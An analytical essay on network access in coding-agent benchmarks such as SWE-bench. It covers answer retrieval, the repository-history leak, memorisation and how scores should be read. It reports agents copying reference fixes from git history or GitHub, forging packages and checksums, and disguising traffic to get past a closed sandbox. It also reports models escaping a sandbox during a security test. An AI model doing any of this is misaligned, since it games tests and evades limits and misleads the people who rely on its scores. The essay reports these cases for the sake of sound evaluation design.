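# Web access in coding-agent benchmarks: what open-book and closed-book scores measure

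## How a coding benchmark works and what network access adds

Coding benchmarks are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic scoring. AI developers and outside evaluators use them to compare how well language models write software. The best-known family, SWE-bench, draws its tasks from bugs already reported and repaired in public open-source projects. The system tested is usually a coding agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. An agent with internet access can sometimes find the published repair instead of working one out, and it gets the same score either way.

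Evaluators disagree about what to do, and some doubt that there is much to fix. Some cut network access and run a closed-book evaluation, in which the agent has only the task, the code that comes with it and what the model learned in training. Others run an open-book evaluation, in which the agent can also use the live web. A third option is to filter access by blocking some addresses or permitting only a few. Other evaluators would rather change the tasks so that no public answer exists.

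### One task from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks that usernames contain only permitted characters. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's public bug tracker, Grosse pointed out that the check accepts a username with a line break at the end. The check used a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break. Grosse proposed using `\A` and `\Z` as the start and end markers instead. Django's developers changed `$` to `\Z` in two places and closed the ticket as fixed.

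That episode became the SWE-bench task django-11099. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) produced such tasks in bulk from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

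The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository, the project's full code folder, as it stood just before the maintainers merged the fix. Repositories in the original benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. Each task also has tests and the change that the developers actually made, which evaluators call the reference fix or gold patch, but these are used only for marking (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

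A program called the harness, or scaffold, runs the attempt. It supplies the model's tools and instructions and places the agent in a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the repository and the software needed to run it. One of the simplest harnesses is mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team uses to compare models on equal terms. It gives the model only a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. On the Django task, an agent might search the code for `UsernameValidator`, open `validators.py`, change the two patterns, try a username that ends in a line break, and stop. The full record of its reasoning, commands and results is called the trajectory. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

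To grade the patch, the harness applies it and runs two groups of tests, defined in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference fix, so they catch patches that break something else. Every task in the original benchmark has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 other tests. The agent does not see the tests, and its patch must pass all of them for the task to count as resolved. Leaderboards report the share of tasks an agent resolves, called its resolve rate.

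A patch need not match the reference fix, so Grosse's version with `\A` should pass too. The grading also ignores how the agent arrived at the patch. This mattered little in 2023, because the models in the first experiments by Jimenez and colleagues had no tools. Each model read the issue and some files that a search program had selected, then wrote a patch. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Models could look up the answer only once harnesses gave them a command line.

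Most current scores come from later editions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released in August 2024, after professional developers screened out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 harder tasks from 41 repositories and makes 731 of those tasks public. SWE-bench Multilingual, according to SWE-bench, applies the original procedure to 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

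None of these benchmarks is the undisputed standard. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and recommended Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) introduced a revised edition in October, which has 642 tasks according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026).

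### What "network access" covers

The phrase lumps together several things that an evaluator can switch on or off separately.

Installing packages is the most ordinary use of network access. Python projects depend on other people's code, which a program called `pip` downloads from a public index. Much of this happens before the agent starts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark evaluations, has described how the scripts that build SWE-bench sandboxes download packages from outside. An agent may want more during the run, to reproduce a bug or try a different version of a dependency. But a package index also carries later releases of the project under repair. Debian's *validators.py*, a file from a packaged copy of Django 4.2, already has the `\Z` that fixes django-11099, so an agent that downloads a recent Django has downloaded the answer, whether or not it meant to.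 Some agents do this deliberately. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, a post by Adams, Patankar and Martin from the AI company Poolside, shows an agent that tried to download a release of the astronomy library astropy and unpack only the file it was supposed to repair, though the command failed.

Reading documentation is mostly harmless, but hidden tests sometimes depend on changes described in release notes. The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which, OpenAI found, the issue text does not explicitly ask for. The parameter was added in Django 4.1, so an agent could learn its name from the documentation for that version.

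General web search adds forum posts, blogs, mirrors and archives to what an agent can reach. Command-line access to a code host is narrower but more direct, because the agent needs only an open connection, not a browser or search tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain shows one such command. The agent requested a list of the files changed in a merged pull request from GitHub's programming interface, and the response also included the changes to each file.

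Other web tools run on the model provider's own servers. The model requests a search, and the provider runs it and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Adams and colleagues reproduce a search call of this general kind from a run of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, where the agent was looking for a published solution to a task about the text game Zork. None of this traffic passes through the sandbox, so cutting the sandbox's network stops `pip`, `curl` and `git clone` but not the provider's search, which has its own setting. "No internet" on a results page can therefore mean either that both were off or that only the sandbox's network was.

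### Three routes to a known fix

These tasks are exposed because each one is made from a merged, public pull request, which supplies the reference fix that the tests are checked against. The fix for django-11099 is in Django's repository, in copies of that repository, in later releases, and in the SWE-bench dataset. Jain reports that an agent reached a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed both the hidden tests and the reference fix. Answer retrieval means obtaining the reference fix, or a later version of the code that contains it, instead of deriving a fix.

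One way a model can get the fix is from its training data. Language models are usually trained on public code, so a model may have seen the fix before the test and may remember it. Evaluators call this training contamination, and network settings have no effect on it. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier django-11099, the model recited the two-line change.

An agent can also get the answer from the live web, by any of the means above. This is a form of runtime contamination, in which the answer reaches the agent during the test.

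The remaining route is also runtime contamination but needs no network. The answer can already be inside the sandbox, usually as later commits in the repository's own history. (A commit is a saved change in Git, the program that tracks versions of the code.) It can also be in other files. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes one case in which a model copied an implementation from a build folder and another in which it recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory. Jain describes a subtler case, in which an agent working on a 2019 bug in `jq`, a small data-processing tool, tried to reproduce it with the copy of `jq` installed in the sandbox. The sandbox was built after the bug was fixed, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that a fix must exist and leaned towards searching for it.

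Each route needs its own countermeasure. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two patches. One hides the project's history and gives the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, and the other blocks GitHub's addresses. Blocking the network alone still lets an agent run `git show` on a later commit, and an agent that has network access can download the history after it has been hidden. Adams and colleagues caught an agent attempting this with a command to clone Django from GitHub and search the log. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) likewise lists "external fix lookup" and "repository-history mining" as separate shortcuts.

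Help can also come from the issue text, which belongs with none of the three. Grosse's ticket, for example, includes a suggested pattern that is almost the same as the reference fix. Some researchers call this a solution leak. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They seem right, at least if the benchmark is meant to imitate a maintainer's actual work, though such suggestions make some tasks very easy.

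### The repository-history leak of 2025

The history route has its own story, which people often run together with web access.

To prepare a sandbox, SWE-bench's scripts copied a project's entire repository from GitHub, ran `git reset --hard` to go back to the commit before the fix, and removed the link to GitHub. The reset changes the files that the agent sees, but the later commits stay in a hidden folder called `.git`. Version tags, the labels that projects attach to releases, may still point to them, and Git has commands for recovering commits that no label points to. In a July 2025 post about shrinking these sandboxes, Epoch AI noted that a model could in theory cheat in either way, but thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time.

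Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading later versions of the code in the repository's history, and someone reported the loophole on the project's public issue tracker. The technique takes little skill. `git log --all` lists commits from every branch and tag, including later ones, and `git show` prints the contents of any of them. In a SWE-Bench Pro trajectory that Adams and colleagues reproduce, the agent needed three commands to search the full history of the automation tool Ansible for a function name, pick the most promising commit, and print the complete fix.

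Members of the SWE-bench team said they had mistakenly believed that their existing code hid later commits. They thought the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models. That estimate deserves only modest weight because it rested on a quick preliminary search, and they had no automatic way to check old trajectories. The fix removed later commits from the official sandbox images, and Jain dates a follow-up clean-up to early 2026.

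Cursor's images predated the repair, as Jain acknowledges, so agents in its standard runs could still search the history for fixes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of trajectories, also found models taking human-written fixes from the history in SWE-bench Verified. Related benchmarks had the same flaw. Poolside's team discovered it in SWE-Bench Pro when the score of a model in training rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no matching gain elsewhere. The team then found it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual, where release tags could reveal the solution.

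Deleting the entire commit history is a crude way to prevent leaks, because it also removes the past commits that developers consult to learn why code looks as it does. Epoch AI argued that a model should have those commits too, but not future ones. Poolside pruned the history outside the current branch. Cursor and the Center for AI Safety replaced the whole history with a single commit, which is safer but removes the legitimate history as well.

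Cursor's strict harness both sealed the history and restricted the network, and Jain presents the resulting fall in scores as the combined effect of the two. Quoting that fall as the effect of web access alone overstates what the web contributed.

### Open book, closed book and what a score measures

The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from exams, where they indicate whether candidates may bring textbooks or notes. Researchers borrowed them for question-answering systems. In 2018 Mihaylov and colleagues released OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that came with a "book" of 1,326 facts. In 2020 Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer used "closed-book question answering" for a task in which a language model must answer without consulting any documents.

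The comparison with question answering fits coding badly in two ways. A closed-book question-answering test measures what the model has stored, but a closed-book coding agent still has an entire repository to read and experiment on. Evaluators also hope the agent is not relying on memory.

The open-book exam is a poor analogy for web access mainly because the web can contain the answer. An exam's textbook explains the subject but rarely answers the exact question, and OpenBookQA's questions require the reader to combine a fact from the book with outside knowledge. For a SWE-bench task, the web holds both explanatory material and the finished fix, sometimes with the tests used to grade it. A closer comparison would be an exam made up of old questions, taken in a library where students can look up the answers. Removing web access doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answers may also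 have been in the model's training data. OpenAI likens this contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before the test.

Construct validity, a concept from psychology and educational testing, is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems in English. A pupil who can add well but is still learning English may score badly. The marking is accurate, and the pupil might get the same score next week, but the score partly measures how well the pupil reads English.

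Answer retrieval, by contrast, raises a coding score. Jain says the standard SWE-Bench Pro score of Cursor's own model "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes". This can happen without the agent breaking any rule. NIST, the US standards institute, took that position in November 2025, saying that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

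The validity of a resolve rate depends on what it is used to claim. It can show that an agent is able to get already-fixed bugs in public projects fixed again, however the agent came by its patches, but it doesn't establish that the agent can work out a fix for a bug nobody has solved. Most leaderboard readers have that second ability in mind.

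## The case for closing the network

Evaluators who close the network want the score to measure what an agent can work out from the code and the issue. Cutting the connection is the simplest way to stop the agent from downloading the reference fix.

### Who closes it, and at what cost

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, announced in November 2025 that it was moving its coding evaluations fully offline. It had weighed honest uses of the internet against cheating for each type of test. In its coding runs, agents used the internet mostly to install packages, which an evaluator can do in advance. In cybersecurity tests, agents also consulted documentation and looked up factorised numbers in a public database, so CAISI lets agents in those tests install packages and reach approved sites.

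Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access "to prevent cheating", according to its page on the benchmark. It installs each task's dependencies in the sandbox beforehand and removes the later project history. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, some of them because their tests need a connection, and it expects the omission to change scores very little. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software includes a version of SWE-bench (Jimenez and colleagues) in which `allow_internet` is off by default.

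*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by the CodeArts Model Team, which trains coding models, shows most clearly what agents lose without web access. The team bans web fetching and acknowledges that some issues contain links or images that an offline agent cannot open, but it judged leaked answers to be the greater risk. The loss is real, because a screenshot of a bug belongs to the report rather than the answer. Evaluators could copy linked material into the sandbox beforehand, although a linked discussion may itself contain the fix. The team also forbids `git log` and `git show`. Where it can't disable them, it searches the trajectories afterwards and fails any successful run that used either one, so agents that read old commits for ordinary reasons fail too.

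Some developers close the network during training too, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to fetch answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained this way, describes an agent that, while repairing the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release to read the fix.

### A new bug has no published fix

An agent with open web access can reach a published fix for every SWE-bench task, through sources such as a merged pull request, a later release or a dataset that lists the answer. It will almost never have a published fix for a user's open bug, so successes that depend on one won't carry over. With the network closed, the agent has to work on the benchmark bug much as it would on a new one.

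Let *d* be the share of tasks that an agent can solve from the code and the issue alone, *h* the further share that it could solve with legitimate help from the web, such as documentation, and *r* the share that it could solve only by finding the published fix. Its closed-book score is then *d*, and its open-book score is *d + h + r*. With web access, it would solve *d + h* of new bugs of the same difficulty.

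So the closed score is too low by *h*, and the open score is too high by *r*. With invented figures of 70% for *d*, 3% for *h* and 15% for *r*, the closed score is 70%, the open score is 88% and the figure the user wants is 73%. The closed score is the better forecast whenever published fixes add more to the score than honest help does. CAISI's policy amounts to a judgement that this is true for coding but not for cybersecurity. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, all four agent configurations that retrieved upstream source scored higher with the network open, but that comparison can't show how much of the gain was *r* and how much was *h*.

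The argument for closing the network applies only to bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A company running an old version of Django may hit a bug that a later version has already fixed, and then the job is to find the published fix.

### Ranking models and tracking progress

Closing the network also makes models easier to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not. It found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, and discovered the difference during a review only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

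Giving every model the same open connection would not solve the problem, because models differ in how readily they look for the answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited successful runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro. They counted a violation only when the trajectory showed that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task in a way that bore on its grade. Among the passed tasks they compared, 73% of Claude Fable 5's involved a violation, compared with 11% for its successor Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates describe particular runs rather than fixed traits of the models. Network settings differed between runs, and many violations used the repository's history rather than the web. Still, with differences this large, a ranking by raw score partly reflects how willing each model is to look up answers.

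Such differences can change which system appears better. *Ouroboros* (2026), which introduces a coding agent, compared two harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro. Both had reached reference material through web search or the repository's history. When the paper excluded every task on which either harness had found the reference solution, the ranking of the two harnesses reversed.

A closed network restricts every model, whether or not it follows instructions. If the network is left on and agents are told not to look up answers, the restriction depends on their compliance. CAISI recommends clear rules but warns that if some models ignore them more than others do, the results will partly measure that difference. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, go further and refuse to count such instructions as a safeguard, because the guarantee would depend on the obedience of the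 system under test.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons of one developer's models over time, which can affect safety decisions. OpenAI tracks and forecasts autonomous coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Raw scores can overstate or understate progress in that ability. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the apparent progress between them may have been in finding answers rather than in coding. GPT-6 Astra then passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had 71 fewer passes with a confirmed violation, so its raw score fell slightly even though its passes without a confirmed violation increased.

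Safety is not a decisive argument for closure, though. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do has reason to give it every tool a real user would have, and CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure that ceiling. Closed coding tests are much better suited to assessing whether a model could do original AI research, where there is no finished answer to find, than whether it could help an attacker break into a known system. The attacker would have access to the web, including published exploits.

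### SWE-Bench Pro V2

The most thorough closed test so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which Scale AI and Reflection AI published in October 2026. They had found a frontier model copying reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks of the original edition. In V2, the sandbox has a normal internet connection during set-up. Once the agent starts, the sandbox can reach only the model endpoint, the address the harness uses to exchange text with the model. The evaluators also switch off the web tools that Claude Code and Codex run outside the sandbox, and they remove the fixing commits from the project history. They restore the connection for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run.

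Some agents tried to work around the closed network. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a public server of Go packages as traffic to the model endpoint, and the sandbox blocked it. In other runs, agents forged packages they could not download. Gemini edited the sandbox's store of downloaded packages or invented checksum entries on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, each faked a version of a package.

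These forgeries passed when the tests ran in the agent's own sandbox. V2 takes only the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the original container and runs the tests there, where the forged files are missing and the patch fails. This also defeats the cruder trick of replacing the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED". A forgery inside the patch would carry over to the fresh container, so the evaluators also search patches for imitation libraries.

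A closed sandbox can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into other companies' systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that evaluators need to monitor the sandbox's boundary after they build it.

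V2 also changed the tasks. Engineers repaired 391 of the original 731 and discarded 89, which left 642. They rewrote instructions that omitted something the hidden tests required. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to pass the tests using only the new instructions. The benchmark includes a Hard split of 51 tasks, chosen because at least two of five model families had failed them.

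| System | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four of 642 tasks when it had no web access and the history did not contain the fixing commit. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that strong models depend on looking up the fix. Models may look it up when they can, as the audits show, but the best of them can pass these tasks without it, so looking up a fix is poor evidence that an agent needed to.

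The repairs complicate comparison with older results. In one task, from the security scanner vuls, the agent must list installed Mac applications. The old instruction was to preserve application names exactly, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No configuration solved it. An agent could hardly have guessed that it had to drop `.app`, but would have seen this at once in the reference fix. When the V2 engineers added the rule to the instruction, all five systems they ran passed. So some of the apparent dependence on lookup in the original edition may have come from information missing from the task. The fuller instructions also have a drawback, since a score of 99.4% on carefully specified tasks doesn't predict performance on a vague two-line bug report.

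### The fix a model remembers

An agent with no web access may still have memorized the fix in training. V2 concedes that its protocol does nothing about this, and that the public fixes in its benchmark are older than the models it tested. The objection to open-web scores that the agent never worked out the answer can therefore also apply to closed-book scores.

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, one of which was that models had memorized some of the tasks. For each task, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that an astropy fix had changed. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and adapt its questions, so the exercise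 shows that the models had memorized some material but not how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI's other reason, faulty tasks, shows how remembering a fix can raise a model's score. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required a function name or behaviour that the issue never mentioned. An agent cannot learn these requirements from the issue, but it can meet them if it remembers the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter, its reasoning showed that it remembered roughly when Django had added the parameter, which closing the network would not have prevented.

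In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity with a repository helps an agent by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing the programs' behaviour. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames the project's own files, classes and functions, reorders definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The system translates the agent's commands back into the original names, so the agent still works on the real program and the usual tests still apply.

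With all four disguises applied, scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost the least, falling from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost the most, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered one model's score by two points and left the other two unchanged.

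Renaming could lower a model's score even if it had memorised nothing, because a name like `QuerySet` is a clue to what the class does and its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, is misleading. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model could not have seen in training. It scored 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is only weak evidence for the memory explanation, because it comes from one model that solved just 19 of the tasks. A loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a difference that small.

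Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, the agents may have known the project without remembering the fix. On one Django task, the disguise lengthened the agent's run from 37 actions to 217, but the agent still submitted the same patch. Most of the extra effort went into finding its way around the code, because it could no longer use its knowledge of where Django keeps things. An experienced Django developer would also have that knowledge, and it would help with a new Django bug. A separate test by the same researchers measured memory of the fix more directly. Experts gave each model a task's identifier and part of the issue, but no code, and asked what it recalled. Every model produced specific details of the patch or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

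This problem is probably smaller for V2. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on the original SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the models it tested are older than those on V2's leaderboard, and newer models are more likely to have been trained on the same code.

### Should recall count when retrieval does not?

Researchers who agree that downloading the fix is cheating disagree about whether recalling it is too. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of how agents search for answers in a sealed sandbox, treats recall as legitimate because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an audit by NVIDIA researchers, allows a model to think about what the project's real fix probably looked like, but counts writing code from a remembered fix as a shortcut. *Recall, not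 reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) likewise lists recalled patches among the ways that agents cheat on security benchmarks.

Gui's rule is enforceable because it puts the boundary at the start of the run, and a sealed sandbox can hold it there. The NVIDIA rule depends on reading a model's reasoning and deciding whether a line of code came from memory or from thought, which is often impossible to tell. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), an earlier study of memorisation, points out that models legitimately learn coding patterns and domain knowledge in training, which makes memory hard to separate from reasoning. For example, a correct two-character change to a regular expression looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Ludwig and colleagues themselves say that no change to the sandbox can block memory, and they rely on instructions to the model instead.

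But being easier to enforce does not make a rule a better account of what the score means. Angulo and colleagues offer a more useful test, under which earlier access to an answer contaminates a score when it lets the system succeed by some means other than the claimed ability. If the claim is that an agent can repair bugs nobody has solved, a memorised patch contaminates the score just as a downloaded one does, because a new bug has no published fix to remember or download. General knowledge of Python or of how Django is organised does not contaminate it, because that knowledge remains useful on the next bug. Validity therefore depends on whether the agent's knowledge transfers to other bugs or is specific to this answer, regardless of whether the agent acquired it in training or at run time.

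To be consistent, someone who wants the network closed should therefore hold that recall should not count either, and accept that closure solves only part of the problem, since a sandbox cannot stop a model from recalling a fix. Solving that part is still a good reason to close the network. But the argument from fair comparison is weaker, because models differ in what they have memorised, and a newer model has usually seen more of the public fixes. Closing the network can even widen the advantage that memory gives, because a model that never learned a fix can no longer look it up.

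## The case for leaving the web open

Evaluators who leave the web open want to test the system that people use. A developer who starts Claude Code gets a model, a harness and a set of tools. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes two of those tools, one that searches the web and one that fetches a page to answer a question about it. An evaluator who removes them is testing a different product. Supporters of open access also think that finding out what other people already know is part of engineering, and they want tests to reward agents that do it well.

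### Terminal-Bench's rules

The most prominent benchmark with an open network is Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to do from a command line. Version 3.0, released in 2026, has 74 tasks in seven domains, and the best agent at its release passed about 34% of them. Its makers say agents show their abilities best with "their full set of tools". They chose to leave the network open, since the software that runs the benchmark can also block network access or limit it to approved addresses, according to Harbor's *Network Policy*.

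Terminal-Bench leaves the network open but sets rules for its use. Version 3.0 tells agents not to look online for solutions or hints to the specific task. Its makers call this instruction "surprisingly effective" but give no figure. For version 2.0, submitters must hand over the trajectory of every successful run. A judging agent reads them all, and a run scores zero if the agent found its solution online. The maintainers rescored several runs to zero because a harness called ForgeCode had downloaded a solution and copied it into the notes file that its agent works from.

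This policy is meant to measure *d + h*, where, as before, *d* is what an agent can solve alone and *h* is what honest web use adds, and to exclude *r*, what only the published answer adds. The score will be too low if an agent loses credit for a task in *d* because it downloaded a solution it could have worked out, and too high if the judge misses a lookup and the agent keeps credit for a task in *r*.

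An open network is less of a problem for Terminal-Bench than for SWE-bench. Contributors propose Terminal-Bench's tasks and reviewers vet them, so a task need not start from a published fix, as every SWE-bench task does. Leaving the network open still requires maintenance. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported, when it released the repaired version 2.1, that changes in outside software had affected nine of version 2.0's 89 tasks by May 2026.

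### The agent as a composite system

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) at the software company Tessl make a more theoretical version of the whole-system argument. They argue that a coding agent combines a model, harness, context, environment and feedback, and that any of these can change a score as much as a new model generation does. Their main evidence is Terminal-Bench results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in nine harnesses. It scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in ForgeCode. They conclude that the benchmark measures the harness too, and that a score attributed to the model alone describes something nobody uses.

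ForgeCode's top score of 79.8% may be inflated, because the harness had been downloading solutions and it is unclear whether the score dates from before or after the rescoring. Without ForgeCode, the scores still range from 58.0% to 75.3%, which is enough to support the argument. But the episode also shows that a whole-system score can reflect copying as well as good harness engineering.

Gorinova and colleagues never discuss web access, so their paper supports open networks only by extension. They agree that end-to-end scores reflect real use, but they object to relying on those scores alone. They compare this to software testing, where developers test each part separately as well as the whole program. They also want every leaderboard submission to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. Running the same agent with and without web access would meet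 that demand, so their argument supports publishing both scores rather than only the open one.

A benchmark meant to test what people use also has no single setup to copy, because users configure their agents differently. In the cloud version of Codex, users can turn internet access off, turn it on or restrict it to an allowlist for each environment, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The closed-book test is the realistic one for a company that keeps access off.

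### How often people search

Human developers have long relied on the web. *Evaluating How Developers Use General-Purpose Web-Search for Code Retrieval* (Rahman, Barson and colleagues, 2018) analysed browser logs from 310 developers over the 14 months to January 2016. An automatic classifier marked 59% of the 149,610 Google queries in the logs as related to code. In a survey cited by *Using clarification questions to improve software developers' Web search* (2022), 85% of developers said they searched the web for source code at least weekly.

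*Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (2019), which drew on millions of Bing queries, lists tutorials, bug fixes, tools, documentation and discussions among the things engineers search for besides code. An agent that looks for an existing fix is therefore doing what professional engineers normally do.

Some of the figures quoted for how often developers search measure code search rather than web search. *Code Search* (2022) summarises a study in which developers at Google averaged twelve queries a day on a specialised code search engine, often to navigate code they already knew. A closed-book agent can do much the same by searching the repository in its sandbox.

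All these habits also predate coding agents. A developer in 2015 who had forgotten how to read a file in Java had to look it up, whereas a current model can usually write that code without searching. The human evidence therefore shows that web search is a legitimate part of the work, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent needs it.

### How often deployed agents search

No public dataset reports the share of bug-fixing sessions in which a deployed agent consults the web, which would be the most useful figure. The nearest substitute is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their agents' logs. Of about two million tool calls, 6,979 (0.3%) were web searches or page fetches. If each of those calls came from a different session, agents used the web in about 39% of sessions. The true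 share is probably well below that, since an agent that searches often goes on to fetch a page.

The 0.3% figure excludes some web use. Another 1.6% of calls ran network commands in the shell, such as `curl`, which can read a web page, and `ssh`, which logs in to another computer. Agents can also read GitHub through its own command-line program, which the dataset counts together with ordinary Git commands. The sessions also cover all kinds of work. Only 12.1% of the prompts were about debugging, and the rate of web use may be different for those.

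Larger collections of logs are less informative on this point, but they also show that dedicated web tools are a small part of what agents do. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on GitHub, nearly all of them Copilot. Browser use is part of the remaining 2.6% or so of calls, along with planning, memory and delegation to other agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 432,510 calls by 43 developers' agents. The three most-used tools, none of which is a web search, made up over 80% of calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex.

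Factory's *Let Me Droid That For You* (2026) analysed 780,000 web calls by the company's agent, Droid. Documentation and learning materials accounted for 40% of queries, and API references (descriptions of the functions a library offers) for another 14%. Droid fetched pages from GitHub more than from any other site, reading source files, issues and pull requests. An agent doing honest research therefore often visits the same site as one looking for a benchmark's answers. Factory had removed all session information from the data, so its figures cannot show how many sessions involved a search.

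Companies that host documentation report much higher numbers, but these are shares of site traffic, not of coding sessions. The same number of page requests could come from many sessions with one lookup each or from a few sessions with thousands. GitBook's *Research* (2026) found that AI agents made 51.8% of purposeful visits to its customers' documentation in one week. Most of those agents were chatbots. Identified coding agents made up less than 7% of the agent traffic, or under 4% of purposeful visits, although about a fifth of agent traffic was unidentified. Counts from Mintlify, a competitor, are hard to reconcile with each other. Wang attributed 45.3% of requests to coding agents in early 2026, while Yang (2026) put agents of every kind at 15.2% at the start of the same year and 66% in July.

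A single web lookup can determine whether an agent completes a task, even when web calls are a small share of the total. An agent that needs the name of a parameter added in last month's release may make a hundred calls to read and edit files, and still fail without the one web call that finds the name. The low share of web calls does weaken the case for open access, because it suggests that closing the network changes nothing in many sessions.

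### When a closed test picks the wrong agent

The best argument for an open network is that a closed one can rank agents wrongly for the people who will use them. Suppose agent A is slightly better at working from the code alone, and agent B is better at noticing that it doesn't know something, finding the right page and judging whether the page applies to the version in use.

| | Alone (*d*) | Honest web use (*h*) | Published fix only (*r*) | Closed score | Open score | New bugs, with web |
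|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 2% | 8% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Agent B | 66% | 9% | 8% | 66% | 83% | 75% |

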